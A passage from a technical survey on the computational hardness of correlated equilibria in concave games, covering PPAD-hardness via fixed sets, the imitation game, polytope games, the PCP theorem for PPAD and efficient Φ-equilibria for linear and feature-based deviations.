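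Foster and Vohra's argument shows how to get low swap regret from calibrated forecasts. Anagnostides and colleagues report that Fishelson, Golowich, Mohri and Schneider combined this argument with the theorem to show that calibrated forecasting in many dimensions can take exponentially many rounds.

### What the bound leaves open

The theorem concerns a learner who wants a guarantee against every possible opponent. In a game, the opponents have payoffs of their own, and their behaviour is more predictable if everybody uses the same algorithm. In finite games, researchers have used this to reduce the number of rounds from about $N/\varepsilon^2$ to about $N/\varepsilon$, which is still proportional to $N$. The lower bound leaves open whether particular algorithms learn quickly when they play each other in high dimensions, but a proof that they do couldn't rely on each player having low swap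 regret whatever the others do.

The guarantee also takes far fewer rounds to achieve against a smaller set of departure functions. For linear functions, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough, and *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026) proves that this is the best possible rate when $T$ is large.

Players or planners who know the payoffs may be able to compute an equilibrium easily, even with the action set in the proof, on which every learner fails. Suppose two players both choose from that set, and their payoffs are linear in each player's table and always add up to zero. A linear program of size proportional to $kn$ then finds an optimal strategy for each player, and the two strategies together form a Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium.

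The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues applies to algorithms that output a list of limited length. It uses payoffs that are quadratic in the player's own action, or action sets more complicated than those in the learning bound. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence. The row-and-column game above belongs to this class.

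## The hardness of computing a correlated equilibrium

The lower bound on learning doesn't apply to someone who knows the whole game and computes an equilibrium directly. If a finite game is given as a full payoff table, solving one linear program produces a correlated equilibrium. With many players the table becomes too large to handle, but a method from 2008 avoids this problem. Having many actions per player is a much more serious obstacle.

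### Many players with few actions

Suppose a hundred players have two actions each, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of three others. Sixteen numbers describe one player's payoffs, so 1,600 describe the game. The linear program for a correlated equilibrium has a variable for each of the $2^{100}$ joint actions, which is too many to write down, but only 200 incentive constraints, one for each player and each switch from one action to the other.

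Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm, "ellipsoid against hope", takes advantage of this. It builds on Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof for finite games, in which an adversary chooses a rate $y_i(a_i, b)$ of switching from each action $a_i$ to each other action $b$. At a joint action $a$, the adversary gains

$$\sum_i \sum_{b} y_i(a_i, b)\,\bigl[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr].$$

If some rates gained at least 1 at every joint action, no correlated equilibrium could exist, because the average gain under a correlated equilibrium is never positive. No such rates exist, because for any rates the players can randomize independently with probabilities that balance the flows between actions, and the average gain is then exactly zero. In Chicken, if the adversary moves each driver in both directions at rate 1, the balancing probabilities are one half each. Row then gains $\frac14(7-6) + \frac14(0-2)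 = -\frac14$ from switching from swerving to driving on and $\frac14$ from the opposite switch, for a total of zero.

The ellipsoid method searches for a point that satisfies many linear inequalities. It keeps an ellipsoid that must contain any solution, tests the centre, and uses an inequality that the centre violates to replace the ellipsoid with a smaller one. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden apply it to the adversary's problem, which they know has no solution, and which has 200 unknowns and $2^{100}$ inequalities in the example. At every step, the balancing probabilities provide a violated inequality, because they make the average gain 0 and a solution would need it to be at least 1. After polynomially many steps, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution and the method stops. By then it has collected a modest number of product distributions, and no choice of rates gains against all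 of them. By duality, some weighted average of these distributions is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown later refined the method to give an exact correlated equilibrium that puts positive probability on only a short list of joint actions. They replaced each product distribution with a single joint action at which the adversary gains nothing. Such a joint action exists because the adversary's average gain under the product distribution is zero.

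*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) states the two conditions that the method needs. Average payoffs under independent play must be efficiently computable, and the number of actions per player must be polynomial in the length of the game's description. Many games fail the second condition. A player who makes a hundred yes-or-no choices has $2^{100}$ actions and about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ ordered pairs of them, so the adversary has too many rates to store. With a continuum of actions, the number of rates is infinite. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden asked in 2008 how hard the problem becomes in such games.

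### PPAD and fixed points

Anagnostides and colleagues answer the question for concave games by comparison with PPAD, a class of search problems whose solutions always exist. In the problem that defines the class, a short program describes an enormous network. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and one given node has an arrow going out but none coming in. The path from that node must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or the end of any other path. Following the path will find its end, but this may take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

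A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it also belongs to PPAD. Two PPAD-complete problems are finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player finite game and finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous map $f$ from a cube to itself, meaning a point that $f$ moves only slightly. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that an exact fixed point, with $f(x) = x$, exists.

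The proof for correlated equilibria starts from a strong version of this result, in which distance is the root mean square of the differences between coordinates, so that opposite corners of $[0,1]^d$ are at distance 1 in every dimension. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some constant $\delta$, it is PPAD-hard to find a point that $f$ moves by at most $\delta$. This hardness result does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD, which the paper assumes for its main theorem, a bound on the running time for two-player games. Nor does it depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for the logic problem 3-SAT, a separate assumption whose refutation in October 2026 is the subject of Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

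Correlated equilibria form a convex set, so the average of two is always another. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, the known techniques for proving PPAD-hardness don't work for problems with this property. The new theorems limit how many joint actions the equilibrium may use, so the allowed solutions no longer form a convex set. If the limit is 100, for example, two equilibria with 100 joint actions each can average to one with 200, which is over the limit.

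### Fixed sets

A fixed set of a map $f$ is a finite, non-empty set $S$ in which every point is a weighted average of images of points in $S$. In symbols, $S \subseteq \operatorname{conv} f(S)$, where $\operatorname{conv} f(S)$ is the set of all weighted averages of points in $f(S)$. A fixed point is a fixed set with one member. A cycle, in which $f$ sends each point to the next and the last back to the first, is also a fixed set.

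The map $f(x) = 1 - x$ on $[0,1]$ has only one fixed point, $1/2$. But $f$ swaps 0 and 1, so $\{0,1\}$ is a fixed set, and both of its members are as far from the fixed point as possible. A finite set is a fixed set of $f$ exactly when its smallest and largest members add up to 1, because the weighted averages of the images then fill the interval between those two members. For example, $\{0.2, 0.3, 0.8\}$ is also a fixed set.

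Now move each point only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its image:

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha f(x).$$

For any $\alpha > 0$, this map has the same fixed points as $f$. When $f(x) = 1-x$, it multiplies a point's distance from $1/2$ by $|1-2\alpha|$, which is less than 1 when $0 < \alpha < 1$. If a fixed set contained a point other than $1/2$, its member furthest from $1/2$ would have to be an average of images that all lie closer to $1/2$, which is impossible. So $\{1/2\}$ is the only fixed set. For example, when $\alpha = 1/4$, the map sends 0 and 1 to $1/4$ and $3/4$, and no average of these is 0 or 1.

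Taking smaller steps doesn't always work. One counterexample, which isn't in the paper, is the map $f(x) = 2x - 1/2$, cut off at 0 and 1. It doubles each point's distance from $1/2$ unless that would take the point outside the interval. The fixed points of $f$ are 0, $1/2$ and 1. It sends $1/4$ to 0 and $3/4$ to 1, so $\{1/4, 3/4\}$ is a fixed set. The map $f_\alpha$ sends $1/4$ to $(1-\alpha)/4$ and $3/4$ to $(3+\alpha)/4$. These images still lie outside the original two points, one on each side, so $\{1/4, 3/4\}$ is a fixed set of $f_\alpha$ for every $\alpha$.

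The approximate version of the definition uses the weight $P(i,j)$ of $f(x_j)$ in the average that should equal $x_i$. The weights for each $i$ add up to 1, so $P$ also describes a random walk that jumps from point $i$ to point $j$ with probability $P(i,j)$. An ε-fixed set is a finite set with such a $P$ for which the mean distance between $x_i$ and its weighted average is at most ε, where the mean weights each point by how often the walk visits it in the long run.

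Anagnostides and colleagues prove an equivalent condition that uses convex functions whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. The average of every such function over the points, weighted by these frequencies, must not exceed its average over their images by more than ε. Convex functions measure spread, so a fixed set is one whose spread $f$ doesn't reduce. The map $1-x$ preserves the spread of $\{0,1\}$, and the doubling map increases that of $\{1/4, 3/4\}$.

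### The imitation game

Given a map $f$ from $[0,1]^d$ to itself, let two players choose points $x$ and $y$ in the cube, with payoffs

$$u_1(x,y) = -|x-y|^2, \qquad u_2(x,y) = -|y - f(x)|^2,$$

where $|\cdot|$ is the root-mean-square distance. Player 1 wants to copy player 2, and player 2 wants to copy the image of player 1's action. Each payoff is concave and quadratic in the player's own action.

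As in the matching game, the best reply to a recommendation is the average of whatever the player is trying to match. A joint-action distribution is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when

$$x = E[\,y \mid x\,] \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = E[\,f(x) \mid y\,]$$

for every recommendation with positive probability. So each recommended $x$ is an average of recommended $y$'s, and each of those is an average of images of recommended $x$'s. The actions recommended to player 1 are therefore a fixed set of $f$.

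The argument also works for approximate equilibria. The players' correlated regrets are the averages of $|x - E[y \mid x]|^2$ and $|y - E[f(x) \mid y]|^2$. If both are at most $\varepsilon$, then on average $x$ is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $E[y \mid x]$ and $y$ is within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $E[f(x) \mid y]$, and player 1's actions form a $2\sqrt\varepsilon$-fixed set.

With the doubling map, this game has a correlated equilibrium that avoids all the fixed points. The mediator recommends $1/4$ or $3/4$ to player 1 and 0.146 or 0.854 to player 2. Both recommendations are low with probability 0.427, both are high with probability 0.427, and each mismatched pair has probability 0.073. If player 1 is told $1/4$, then $y$ is 0.146 with probability 0.854 and 0.854 with probability 0.146, which averages to 0.25. If player 2 is told 0.146, then $f(x)$ is 0 with probability 0.854 and 1 with probability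 0.146, which averages to 0.146. Each average equals the recommendation, and the same is true for the high recommendations, so both players obey.

Some fixed sets don't come from an equilibrium. For example, if $f(x) = 1-x$, then $\{0,1\}$ is a fixed set, but the only correlated equilibrium of the imitation game is the point mass on $(1/2, 1/2)$. Let $p = x - 1/2$ and $q = y - 1/2$. Player 1's condition makes the average of $pq$ equal to the average of $p^2$, and player 2's makes it equal to minus the average of $q^2$. Both averages of squares must then be zero, so $x = y = 1/2$ with probability 1. The hardness proof still holds because it only uses the fact that every equilibrium gives a fixed set. This means that if fixed sets are hard to find, correlated equilibria are too.

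Nash equilibria of the imitation game are simpler because the players choose independently. Player 1's only best reply is the average of player 2's strategy, so player 1 doesn't randomize. Then $y = f(x)$ and $x = y$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$.

### Many scales at once

It remains to show that finding a small fixed set is as hard as finding a fixed point. For cycles, a single small step size is enough. Suppose $f$ never increases a distance by more than a factor $L$, and $f_\alpha$ has a cycle of $k$ points. Neighbouring points in the cycle are at most $\alpha$ apart, so any two points in it are at most $k\alpha$ apart. The displacements $f(x) - x$ add up to zero around the cycle, and they are nearly equal because the points are close together, so each has size at most $(L+1)k\alpha$. With $L = 2$ and ten points, a step size of $1/300$ guarantees that $f$ moves each point by at most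 0.1.

With the doubling map, $\{1/4, 3/4\}$ is a fixed set at every step size $\alpha$, but the weights depend on $\alpha$. For the images to average to $1/4$, the image of $3/4$ needs weight $\alpha/(2+2\alpha)$, which is $1/4$ at $\alpha = 1$, $1/6$ at $\alpha = 1/2$ and $1/10$ at $\alpha = 1/4$. The proof uses this by requiring the same weights to work for several step sizes.

It takes $r$ copies of the cube, with step sizes $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_r$, and defines

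$$g\bigl(x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(r)}\bigr) = \bigl(f_{\alpha_1}(x^{(1)}), \dots, f_{\alpha_r}(x^{(r)})\bigr).$$

A fixed point of $g$ consists of $r$ points of the original cube, and the same weights $P$ must give the right average in every copy. For example, with two points, the doubling map and a weight of $1/4$ on the other point, the points can be $1/4$ and $3/4$ in the copy with $\alpha = 1$. In any copy with a smaller step size, they must coincide at a fixed point of $f$.

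A larger set can avoid this problem. Suppose each copy uses the points $1/4$ and $3/4$, with the correct weight for that copy, and the walk switches between them independently in each copy. The $2^r$ combinations then form a fixed set of $g$ that contains no fixed point of $f$ in any copy. This set has $2^r$ points, so a limit of $K$ points rules it out once $r$ exceeds $\log_2 K$.

If the same weights worked at every step size, the proof would be short. As the step size $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, the points approach limits (along some sequence of step sizes), and each limit is a weighted average of the limits. A limit that lies furthest in a given direction can only be an average of limits equally far in that direction. So if the walk can reach every point from every other, all the limits coincide at a single point $x$. (If it can't, we restrict the set to a part where it can.) At every step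 size, the average of the points, weighted by the walk's long-run frequencies, equals the same average of their images under $f$. In the limit, this becomes $x = f(x)$.

With finitely many copies, the proof uses entropy, which measures how hard a random outcome is to predict. Suppose the walk starts at a point drawn from its long-run frequencies and stops after each step with probability $t$, so that it runs for about $1/t$ steps. The entropy of the stopping point, given the starting point, never falls as the runs get longer, and it can't exceed $\log K$ if the set has $K$ points. Each copy's run length is much longer than the previous copy's. So for some copy, this entropy is at most $(\log K)/r$ higher than it is at the previous copy's run length.

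In that copy, the step size $\alpha$ is tiny compared with the previous copy's stopping probability, and the copy's own stopping probability $t$ is tiny compared with $\alpha$. During the shorter run, the average position drifts by at most about $\alpha$ per step, which isn't enough to spread the points out. The longer run spreads them only slightly more, because the variance rises by at most twice the increase in entropy. But the longer run has enough steps for the drift to carry the walk out of the cube unless the displacements $f(x) - x$ nearly cancel, so their average is at most about $t/\alpha$. Since the points are close together, their displacements are similar, and so $f$ must move some point by very little.

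Anagnostides and colleagues had studied fixed sets for most of a year and could prove hardness for sets of constant size in low dimensions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then came up with the argument that uses many scales, which they simplified and rewrote.

### What the theorems rule out

Here are the results, where $C \ge 1$ can be any fixed number and $c > 0$ is a constant that depends on $C$.

| Problem | Accuracy | Points allowed | Result |
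|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of a Lipschitz map on $[0,1]^d$ | $d^{-c}$ | $d^C$ | PPAD-hard |
| Correlated equilibrium, two-player concave games on $[0,1]^d$ | $d^{-c}$ | $d^C$ | PPAD-hard |
| The same, with payoffs available only through queries | $d^{-c}$ | $d^C$ | $2^{\Omega(d/\log d)}$ queries |
| Correlated equilibrium, multilinear payoffs on polytopes, description of length $N$ | $2^{-\mathrm{poly}(N)}$ | $N^C$ | PPAD-hard |
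| The same | $N^{-c}$ | $N^C$ | PPAD-hard, given the PCP theorem for PPAD |

A Lipschitz map increases distances by at most a fixed factor. The theorem on fixed sets also requires that a program can evaluate the map in polynomial time. Putting $g$ into the imitation game gives the result for concave games, so the result holds even when each payoff is quadratic in the player's own action.

The query bound holds without any assumption about PPAD. It applies to any randomized algorithm that learns about the game only through payoff queries at chosen joint actions and succeeds with probability at least $2/3$. Finding an approximate fixed point of a Lipschitz map in $d_0$ dimensions takes $2^{\Omega(d_0)}$ evaluations, a result that goes back to Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis in 1989. The game uses about $\log d_0$ copies of the cube, so its dimension $d$ is proportional to $d_0 \log d_0$,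 which explains the $\log d$ in the exponent. Answering each payoff query takes about $\log d_0$ evaluations of the map.

Concave games always have a correlated equilibrium that is a single joint action, and in the imitation game it takes only $2d$ numbers to write down. The difficulty is finding an equilibrium, and it remains even if the algorithm may output $d^C$ joint actions instead of one.

The theorem first fixes the limit $d^C$ on the number of points, then gives an accuracy $d^{-c}$ at which the problem is hard. At least for fixed sets, $c$ has to be larger than $C$, as a simple iteration shows. If we apply $f$ repeatedly from any starting point to get $T$ points and give them equal weight, every point after the first is exactly the image of the one before it. The first point is at most 1 away from the image of the last, so the average error is at most $1/T$. So $1/\varepsilon$ points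 are always enough for an ε-fixed set.

For correlated equilibria, the theorem excludes algorithms that run in time polynomial in $d$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. At accuracy $\varepsilon = d^{-c}$, the output of such an algorithm has length at most $d^C$, where $C$ doesn't depend on $c$. The theorem doesn't exclude algorithms that run in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$, because their output could grow longer as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

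At constant accuracy, correlated equilibria are still easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The learning algorithms from 2023 find an ε-correlated equilibrium of a concave game in polynomial time for any fixed ε. In a mixed ε-Nash equilibrium of the imitation game, the average of player 2's strategy is a point that $f$ moves by at most $(1+L)\sqrt\varepsilon$. By Rubinstein's theorem, such points are hard to find when ε is a small enough constant. The two problems become equally hard only when the required accuracy improves with the dimension.

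The exponent $c$ is also enormous. If $L = 1$ and the target is a point that $f$ moves by at most 0.1, the formulas in the proof require 51,200 copies of the cube for each doubling of $K$, and each step size is 65,536,000 times smaller than the one before. The hardness result therefore applies only at an accuracy of about $K^{-1{,}300{,}000}$. A more careful proof might give a much smaller exponent, but the current theorem has no bearing on whether one can find an equilibrium with a regret of 1% in 50 dimensions.

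The hardness also applies to sampling programs, because one can use their samples to find a fixed point. If the accuracy is high enough, $f$ moves the sampled point in some copy by only a small amount on average. Two independent samples then contain an approximate fixed point with probability at least $3/4$, and one can find it by testing every copy.

Anagnostides and colleagues also conclude that finding any mixture of Nash equilibria, with the same limits on accuracy and length, is PPAD-hard, because every such mixture is a correlated equilibrium.

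### Linear payoffs on polytopes

The imitation game has quadratic payoffs, but many games have payoffs that are linear in each player's own action, and the two polytope results concern such games. Each action set is a polytope given by an explicit list of linear inequalities, and each payoff is an explicit sum of terms that each contain at most one coordinate from each player's action. The results hold even for a constant number of players.

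The proof has to remove the quadratic terms from the imitation game. Expanding the square gives

$$-|x-y|^2 = \tfrac{2}{d}\,x \cdot y - |x|^2 - |y|^2.$$

The product $x \cdot y$ already has the right form, and player 1 can't influence $|y|^2$. To deal with $|x|^2$, the proof moves it into the constraints. For each coordinate $x$, the player also chooses numbers $w_1, \dots, w_m$ and $t$, all between 0 and 1, subject to

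$$w_j \le 2w_{j-1}, \qquad w_j \le 2(1 - w_{j-1}), \qquad t \ge x - \sum_{j=1}^m 4^{-j} w_j,$$

with $w_0 = x$. The player pays $t$ as a cost and so wants each $w_j$ to be as large as possible. Holding back an early $w_j$ to make room for later ones never pays. Each later number can rise by at most twice as much as the one before it, but counts for only a quarter as much. At $x = 1/4$ with $m = 2$, the best choice is $w_1 = 1/2$ and $w_2 = 1$, so $t = 1/4 - 1/8 - 1/16 = 1/16$, which is exactly $x^2$. In general, the smallest possible $t$ follows the curve $x^2$ with $2^m$ straight pieces. With $m = 10$, there are 1,024 pieces and the error is at most $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Ten extra numbers per coordinate are thus enough, where listing the pieces one by one would take a thousand. GPT-6 Astra suggested this step too.

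Player 2's payoff contains $f(x)$, which must now be a polynomial of constant degree. A term such as $y_1 x_1 x_2$ isn't allowed, because it contains two coordinates of player 1's action. So the game has additional players who each copy $x$, and the term takes $x_1$ from one copy and $x_2$ from another. A large reward in player 1's payoff for matching the copies keeps them close to $x$.

Computing a correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-hard when the accuracy is exponentially small in the length of the game's description. Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of these games is in PPAD, and every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the problem is PPAD-complete. An efficient algorithm for computing either kind of equilibrium would therefore give one for the other.

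### The PCP theorem for PPAD

To get the same result at polynomial accuracy, the proof has to start from a stronger hardness result. The map $f$ comes from a generalized circuit, a network of nodes with values between 0 and 1. A gate computes each node's value from at most two other nodes, for instance by adding, subtracting or comparing their values. The circuit can contain loops, so finding values consistent with every gate is a fixed-point problem. For some constant $\tau$, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy every gate to within $\tau$.

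Because the root-mean-square distance averages over coordinates, a point that $f$ moves by a small constant amount can still violate a few gates badly. To ensure that every gate holds in a circuit with $d$ nodes, the proof requires a point that $f$ moves by at most $\tau/(4d)$. The number of copies of the cube then grows at least as fast as $d^2$, and the accuracy becomes exponentially small.

Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that the circuit problem remains PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail completely. The conjecture is called PCP for PPAD, after the PCP theorem for NP, which implies that for some kinds of constraints it is NP-hard to satisfy even nearly all of them. If some gates may fail, a point that $f$ moves by a small constant amount is good enough, so the number of copies falls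 to about $\log N$ and the accuracy is polynomial.

OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 in a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which Fortnow (2026) described the next day in *Open No More*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue that Claude assembled for Fortnow, lists the result as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD". "Quasilinear" means that the circuits are larger than the original problem only by logarithmic factors. The original conjecture asked for this stronger form, according to Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models*. The hardness of equilibria would follow even with a polynomial increase in size.

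Only some results in the collection have formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share of papers with Lean code at about 45%, and notes that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers without it. Neither Anagnostides and colleagues nor Panageas and colleagues mention a Lean check when they discuss the PCP proof, and both groups still state the results that depend on the proof as conditional.

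The last row of the table depended on a conjecture that the other rows did not need, and the PCP theorem removes that dependence. Finding a correlated equilibrium at polynomial accuracy is therefore PPAD-hard even when the payoffs are linear in each player's own action and the whole game is written out explicitly.

The theorem also settles questions about markets, because Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* that, for a broad class of markets, finding prices at which every buyer gets a nearly optimal bundle is PPAD-hard if and only if the conjecture holds. The theorem can't extend to large fractions of failing gates, though. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where more than a fifth of the gates may fail.

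### Games played in sequence

Anagnostides and colleagues list the question as open for extensive-form games such as poker. In these games, too, payoffs are linear in each player's own action and the action sets are polytopes, but the polytopes' constraints follow the tree of possible moves. The constraints that imitate $x^2$ in the hardness proof don't follow such a tree, so the proof doesn't carry over.

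Earlier hardness results for extensive-form games apply even to coarse correlated equilibria, but only when the answer must be a mixture of a small number of product distributions. They don't rule out a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a mixture of more product distributions.

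## Weaker equilibria from fewer deviations

The hardness results depend on the requirement that a correlated equilibrium withstand every departure function. If players may use only some departure functions, the equilibria are weaker but easier to compute. Choose a set $\Phi_i$ of departure functions for each player. A distribution $\mu$ is a Φ-equilibrium if

$$\int \bigl[u_i(\varphi_i(a_i), a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr]\, d\mu(a) \;\le\; 0$$

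for every player $i$ and every $\varphi_i$ in $\Phi_i$. If $\Phi_i$ contains every departure function, this is a correlated equilibrium, and if it contains only the constant ones, it is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Adding functions can only remove equilibria, and a Nash equilibrium meets the condition for every choice of Φ.

Two choices between these extremes have efficient algorithms. The first is the set of linear deviations, which have the form $\varphi(x) = Mx + b$, where $M$ is a matrix and $b$ a vector, and must map the action set into itself. The second is more general. It fixes a list $m(x)$ of $k$ functions of the action, called features, and allows every deviation of the form $\varphi(x) = K m(x)$, where $K$ is a matrix, that stays in the action set. If the features are the coordinates of $x$ and the constant 1, these are the linear deviations. If they also include products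 of two or three coordinates, the deviations are cubic polynomials.

The table, based on Anagnostides and colleagues, shows how the difficulty of computing an equilibrium depends on the deviations and the payoffs when actions have $d$ dimensions and the number of players is constant. "Fast" means in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

| Deviations allowed | Numbers needed to describe one | Payoffs linear in own action | Quadratic concave payoffs | General concave payoffs |
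|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $d$ | fast | fast | fast |
| Linear | $d(d+1)$ | fast | fast | fast |
| Built from $k$ features | $dk$ | fast | fast | polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All | no finite number | PPAD-hard on general polytopes | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

### What linear deviations can and can't do

Consider again the mediator who recommends $(1/2, 1)$ or $(-1/2, -1)$ with equal probability, when both players choose from $[-1,1]$ and the payoffs are $xy$ and 0. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but player 1 gains 1/2 by doubling each recommendation. Doubling is not an allowed linear deviation, because the map $x \mapsto 2x$ sends 1 to 2, which is not an available action, and if we cut it off at $-1$ and 1 it is no longer linear.

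A map $x \mapsto ax + b$ keeps $[-1,1]$ inside itself only if $|a| + |b| \le 1$. Such a map earns player 1 $a/2$ on average, while obeying earns $1/2$, so no linear deviation gains anything. Quadratic deviations don't help either, because their $x^2$ term has the same value at $1/2$ and $-1/2$ and cancels out, and the coefficient of $x$ can't exceed 1. But the cubic $3x - 4x^3$ maps $[-1,1]$ into itself and sends $1/2$ to $1$ and $-1/2$ to $-1$, so it gains the full $1/2$.

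Linear deviations do break some other coarse correlated equilibria. In the matching game on $[0,1]$, one such equilibrium draws $t$ uniformly and recommends $t$ to player 1 and $3t/4$ to player 2. Player 1 can multiply each recommendation by $3/4$, which matches player 2 exactly and gains $1/48$, player 1's entire correlated regret.

Player 2 would like to play $4/3$ of each recommendation. This is not a valid linear deviation because it sends 1 to $4/3$, and a linear deviation must map the whole action set into itself, even though player 2's recommendations never exceed $3/4$. The best valid one is $y \mapsto \frac{6}{7}y + \frac{1}{7}$, which gains $1/112$, less than half of player 2's correlated regret. How much a linear deviation can gain therefore depends partly on actions that the mediator never recommends.

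Linear deviations matter, for example, in Bayesian games, where players have private information. Mansour and colleagues showed in 2022 that a rational opponent can exploit a learner in such a game unless the learner keeps its regret against linear deviations low.

### Computing linear correlated equilibria

Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues gave polynomial-time algorithms for linear correlated equilibria in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*. They adapt Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope". The ellipsoid method searches for a set of deviations, each given by a matrix and a vector for one player, whose total gain is positive at every joint action. For each candidate set, the algorithm finds a fixed point of each player's map. The deviations leave the joint action made of these fixed points unchanged, so their total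 gain there is zero and the candidate fails. As in finite games, some probability distribution over the joint actions found this way is an approximate equilibrium.

Fixed points of linear maps are easy to find, because $x = Mx + b$ is a system of linear equations. It is harder to tell whether a linear map is a valid deviation, meaning that it sends every point of the action set back into the set. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can always decide this if it can access the set only through a membership or separation procedure.

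They avoid this by testing a weaker condition, whether the map has a fixed point in the action set. If it does, the algorithm uses that point, even if the map is invalid. On $[0,1]$, for example, $2x - 1/2$ sends 1 to $3/2$, but its fixed point is $1/2$, and a player who plays $1/2$ gains nothing from the map. If there is no fixed point in the set, the displacements $\varphi(x) - x$ form a convex set that doesn't contain zero, so there is a direction in which the map moves every action forward. The map therefore sends the action furthest in that direction outside the set. For instance, $x/2 + 0.6$ moves every action in $[0,1]$ upwards and sends 1 to 1.1. This action proves that the map is invalid and gives the ellipsoid method an inequality that excludes the map without excluding any valid deviation.

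The original theorem concerns payoffs that are linear in each player's own action. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that it extends to concave payoffs, because a deviation that leaves an action unchanged gains nothing, whatever the payoff function.

The output is a list of single joint actions. The players' actions need not repeat in this list, so the correlated regret can stay large, as in the two-point example. In the Sioux Falls traffic game, each player's flows have 53 free dimensions, so a linear deviation is described by $53 \times 54 = 2{,}862$ numbers. With two players, the ellipsoid method has 5,724 unknowns and stores a matrix of about 33 million entries. This is feasible, while using a grid with $10^{106}$ points is not.

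### Expected fixed points

Features allow much richer deviations. Any finite list of departure functions can be written this way, with $d$ features for each function. So can all polynomials up to a fixed degree, but the number of features grows quickly with the degree. In 53 dimensions there are 1,485 products of at most two coordinates and 27,720 of at most three. Specifying a cubic deviation therefore takes about 1.5 million numbers. With two players, the ellipsoid method's matrix would have more than eight trillion entries, which makes the method impractical here even though it runs in polynomial time.

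The algorithm for linear deviations fails at its main step, because finding a fixed point of a polynomial map is PPAD-hard, even for polynomials of some constant degree. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) avoid this by looking for an expected fixed point, a distribution over actions with

$$E[\varphi(x)] = E[x].$$

For example, $\varphi(x) = 4x(1-x)$ maps $[0,1]$ into itself. It raises $1/2$ to 1 and lowers 1 to 0. If a player plays $1/2$ with probability $2/3$ and 1 with probability $1/3$, the deviation leaves the average action at $2/3$, although neither action is a fixed point.

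If a payoff is linear in the player's own action and the other players choose independently, the expected payoff depends on that action only through its average, so the deviation gains nothing. The product of the players' expected fixed points can then replace the joint action made of fixed points that is used for linear deviations. The rest of the method is unchanged.

An expected fixed point always exists, and a second ellipsoid method inside the first can find it. If there were none, $\varphi$ would move every action forward in some direction $v$, but it can't move the action furthest in that direction any further without leaving the set. The inner method tries directions one by one, collects the furthest action in each, and finds probabilities for these actions that form an expected fixed point. If $\varphi$ moves one of these actions out of the set, the deviation is invalid and the outer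 method excludes it.

### Payoffs with curvature

When payoffs are strictly concave, a deviation can raise a player's expected payoff even if it leaves the average action unchanged. Suppose a player with payoff $-(x - 1/2)^2$ plays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the deviation is to always play $1/2$. The average action is $1/2$ in both cases, so the player's mixture is an expected fixed point of the deviation, but the deviation gains $1/4$ because it removes the spread.

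The distribution therefore has to satisfy a stronger condition, that the deviation gains nothing for any concave payoff. Its support is then a fixed set of $\varphi$, and the search for a small one is PPAD-hard at high accuracy. At moderate accuracy, the iteration that produces short fixed sets also works here. If $x^1, \dots, x^M$ come from applying the deviation repeatedly to any action $x^0$, and the player plays each of $x^0, \dots, x^{M-1}$ with equal probability, the gain from deviating is

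$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \bigl[u(x^{j+1}) - u(x^j)\bigr] \;=\; \frac{u(x^M) - u(x^0)}{M},$$

because all the intermediate terms cancel. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the gain is at most $1/M$. In the example with the deviation to $1/2$, starting from 0 and taking ten steps gives a distribution that plays 0 once in ten times and $1/2$ otherwise, and the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.025.

Anagnostides and colleagues use this in place of the expected fixed point to obtain an algorithm for Φ-equilibria in general concave games that runs in time polynomial in $d$, $k$ and $1/\varepsilon$. In a learning version of the algorithm, a player's regret against all deviations built from the features falls to $\varepsilon$ after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ and polynomial in $d$ and $k$. The lower bound on learning rules out such a guarantee for swap regret.

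Learning algorithms often replace a concave payoff with its slope at the current action, since the gain $u(\varphi(x)) - u(x)$ is never more than $\nabla u(x) \cdot (\varphi(x) - x)$. That shortcut doesn't work here, because the cancelling sum bounds the gain but not this larger quantity.

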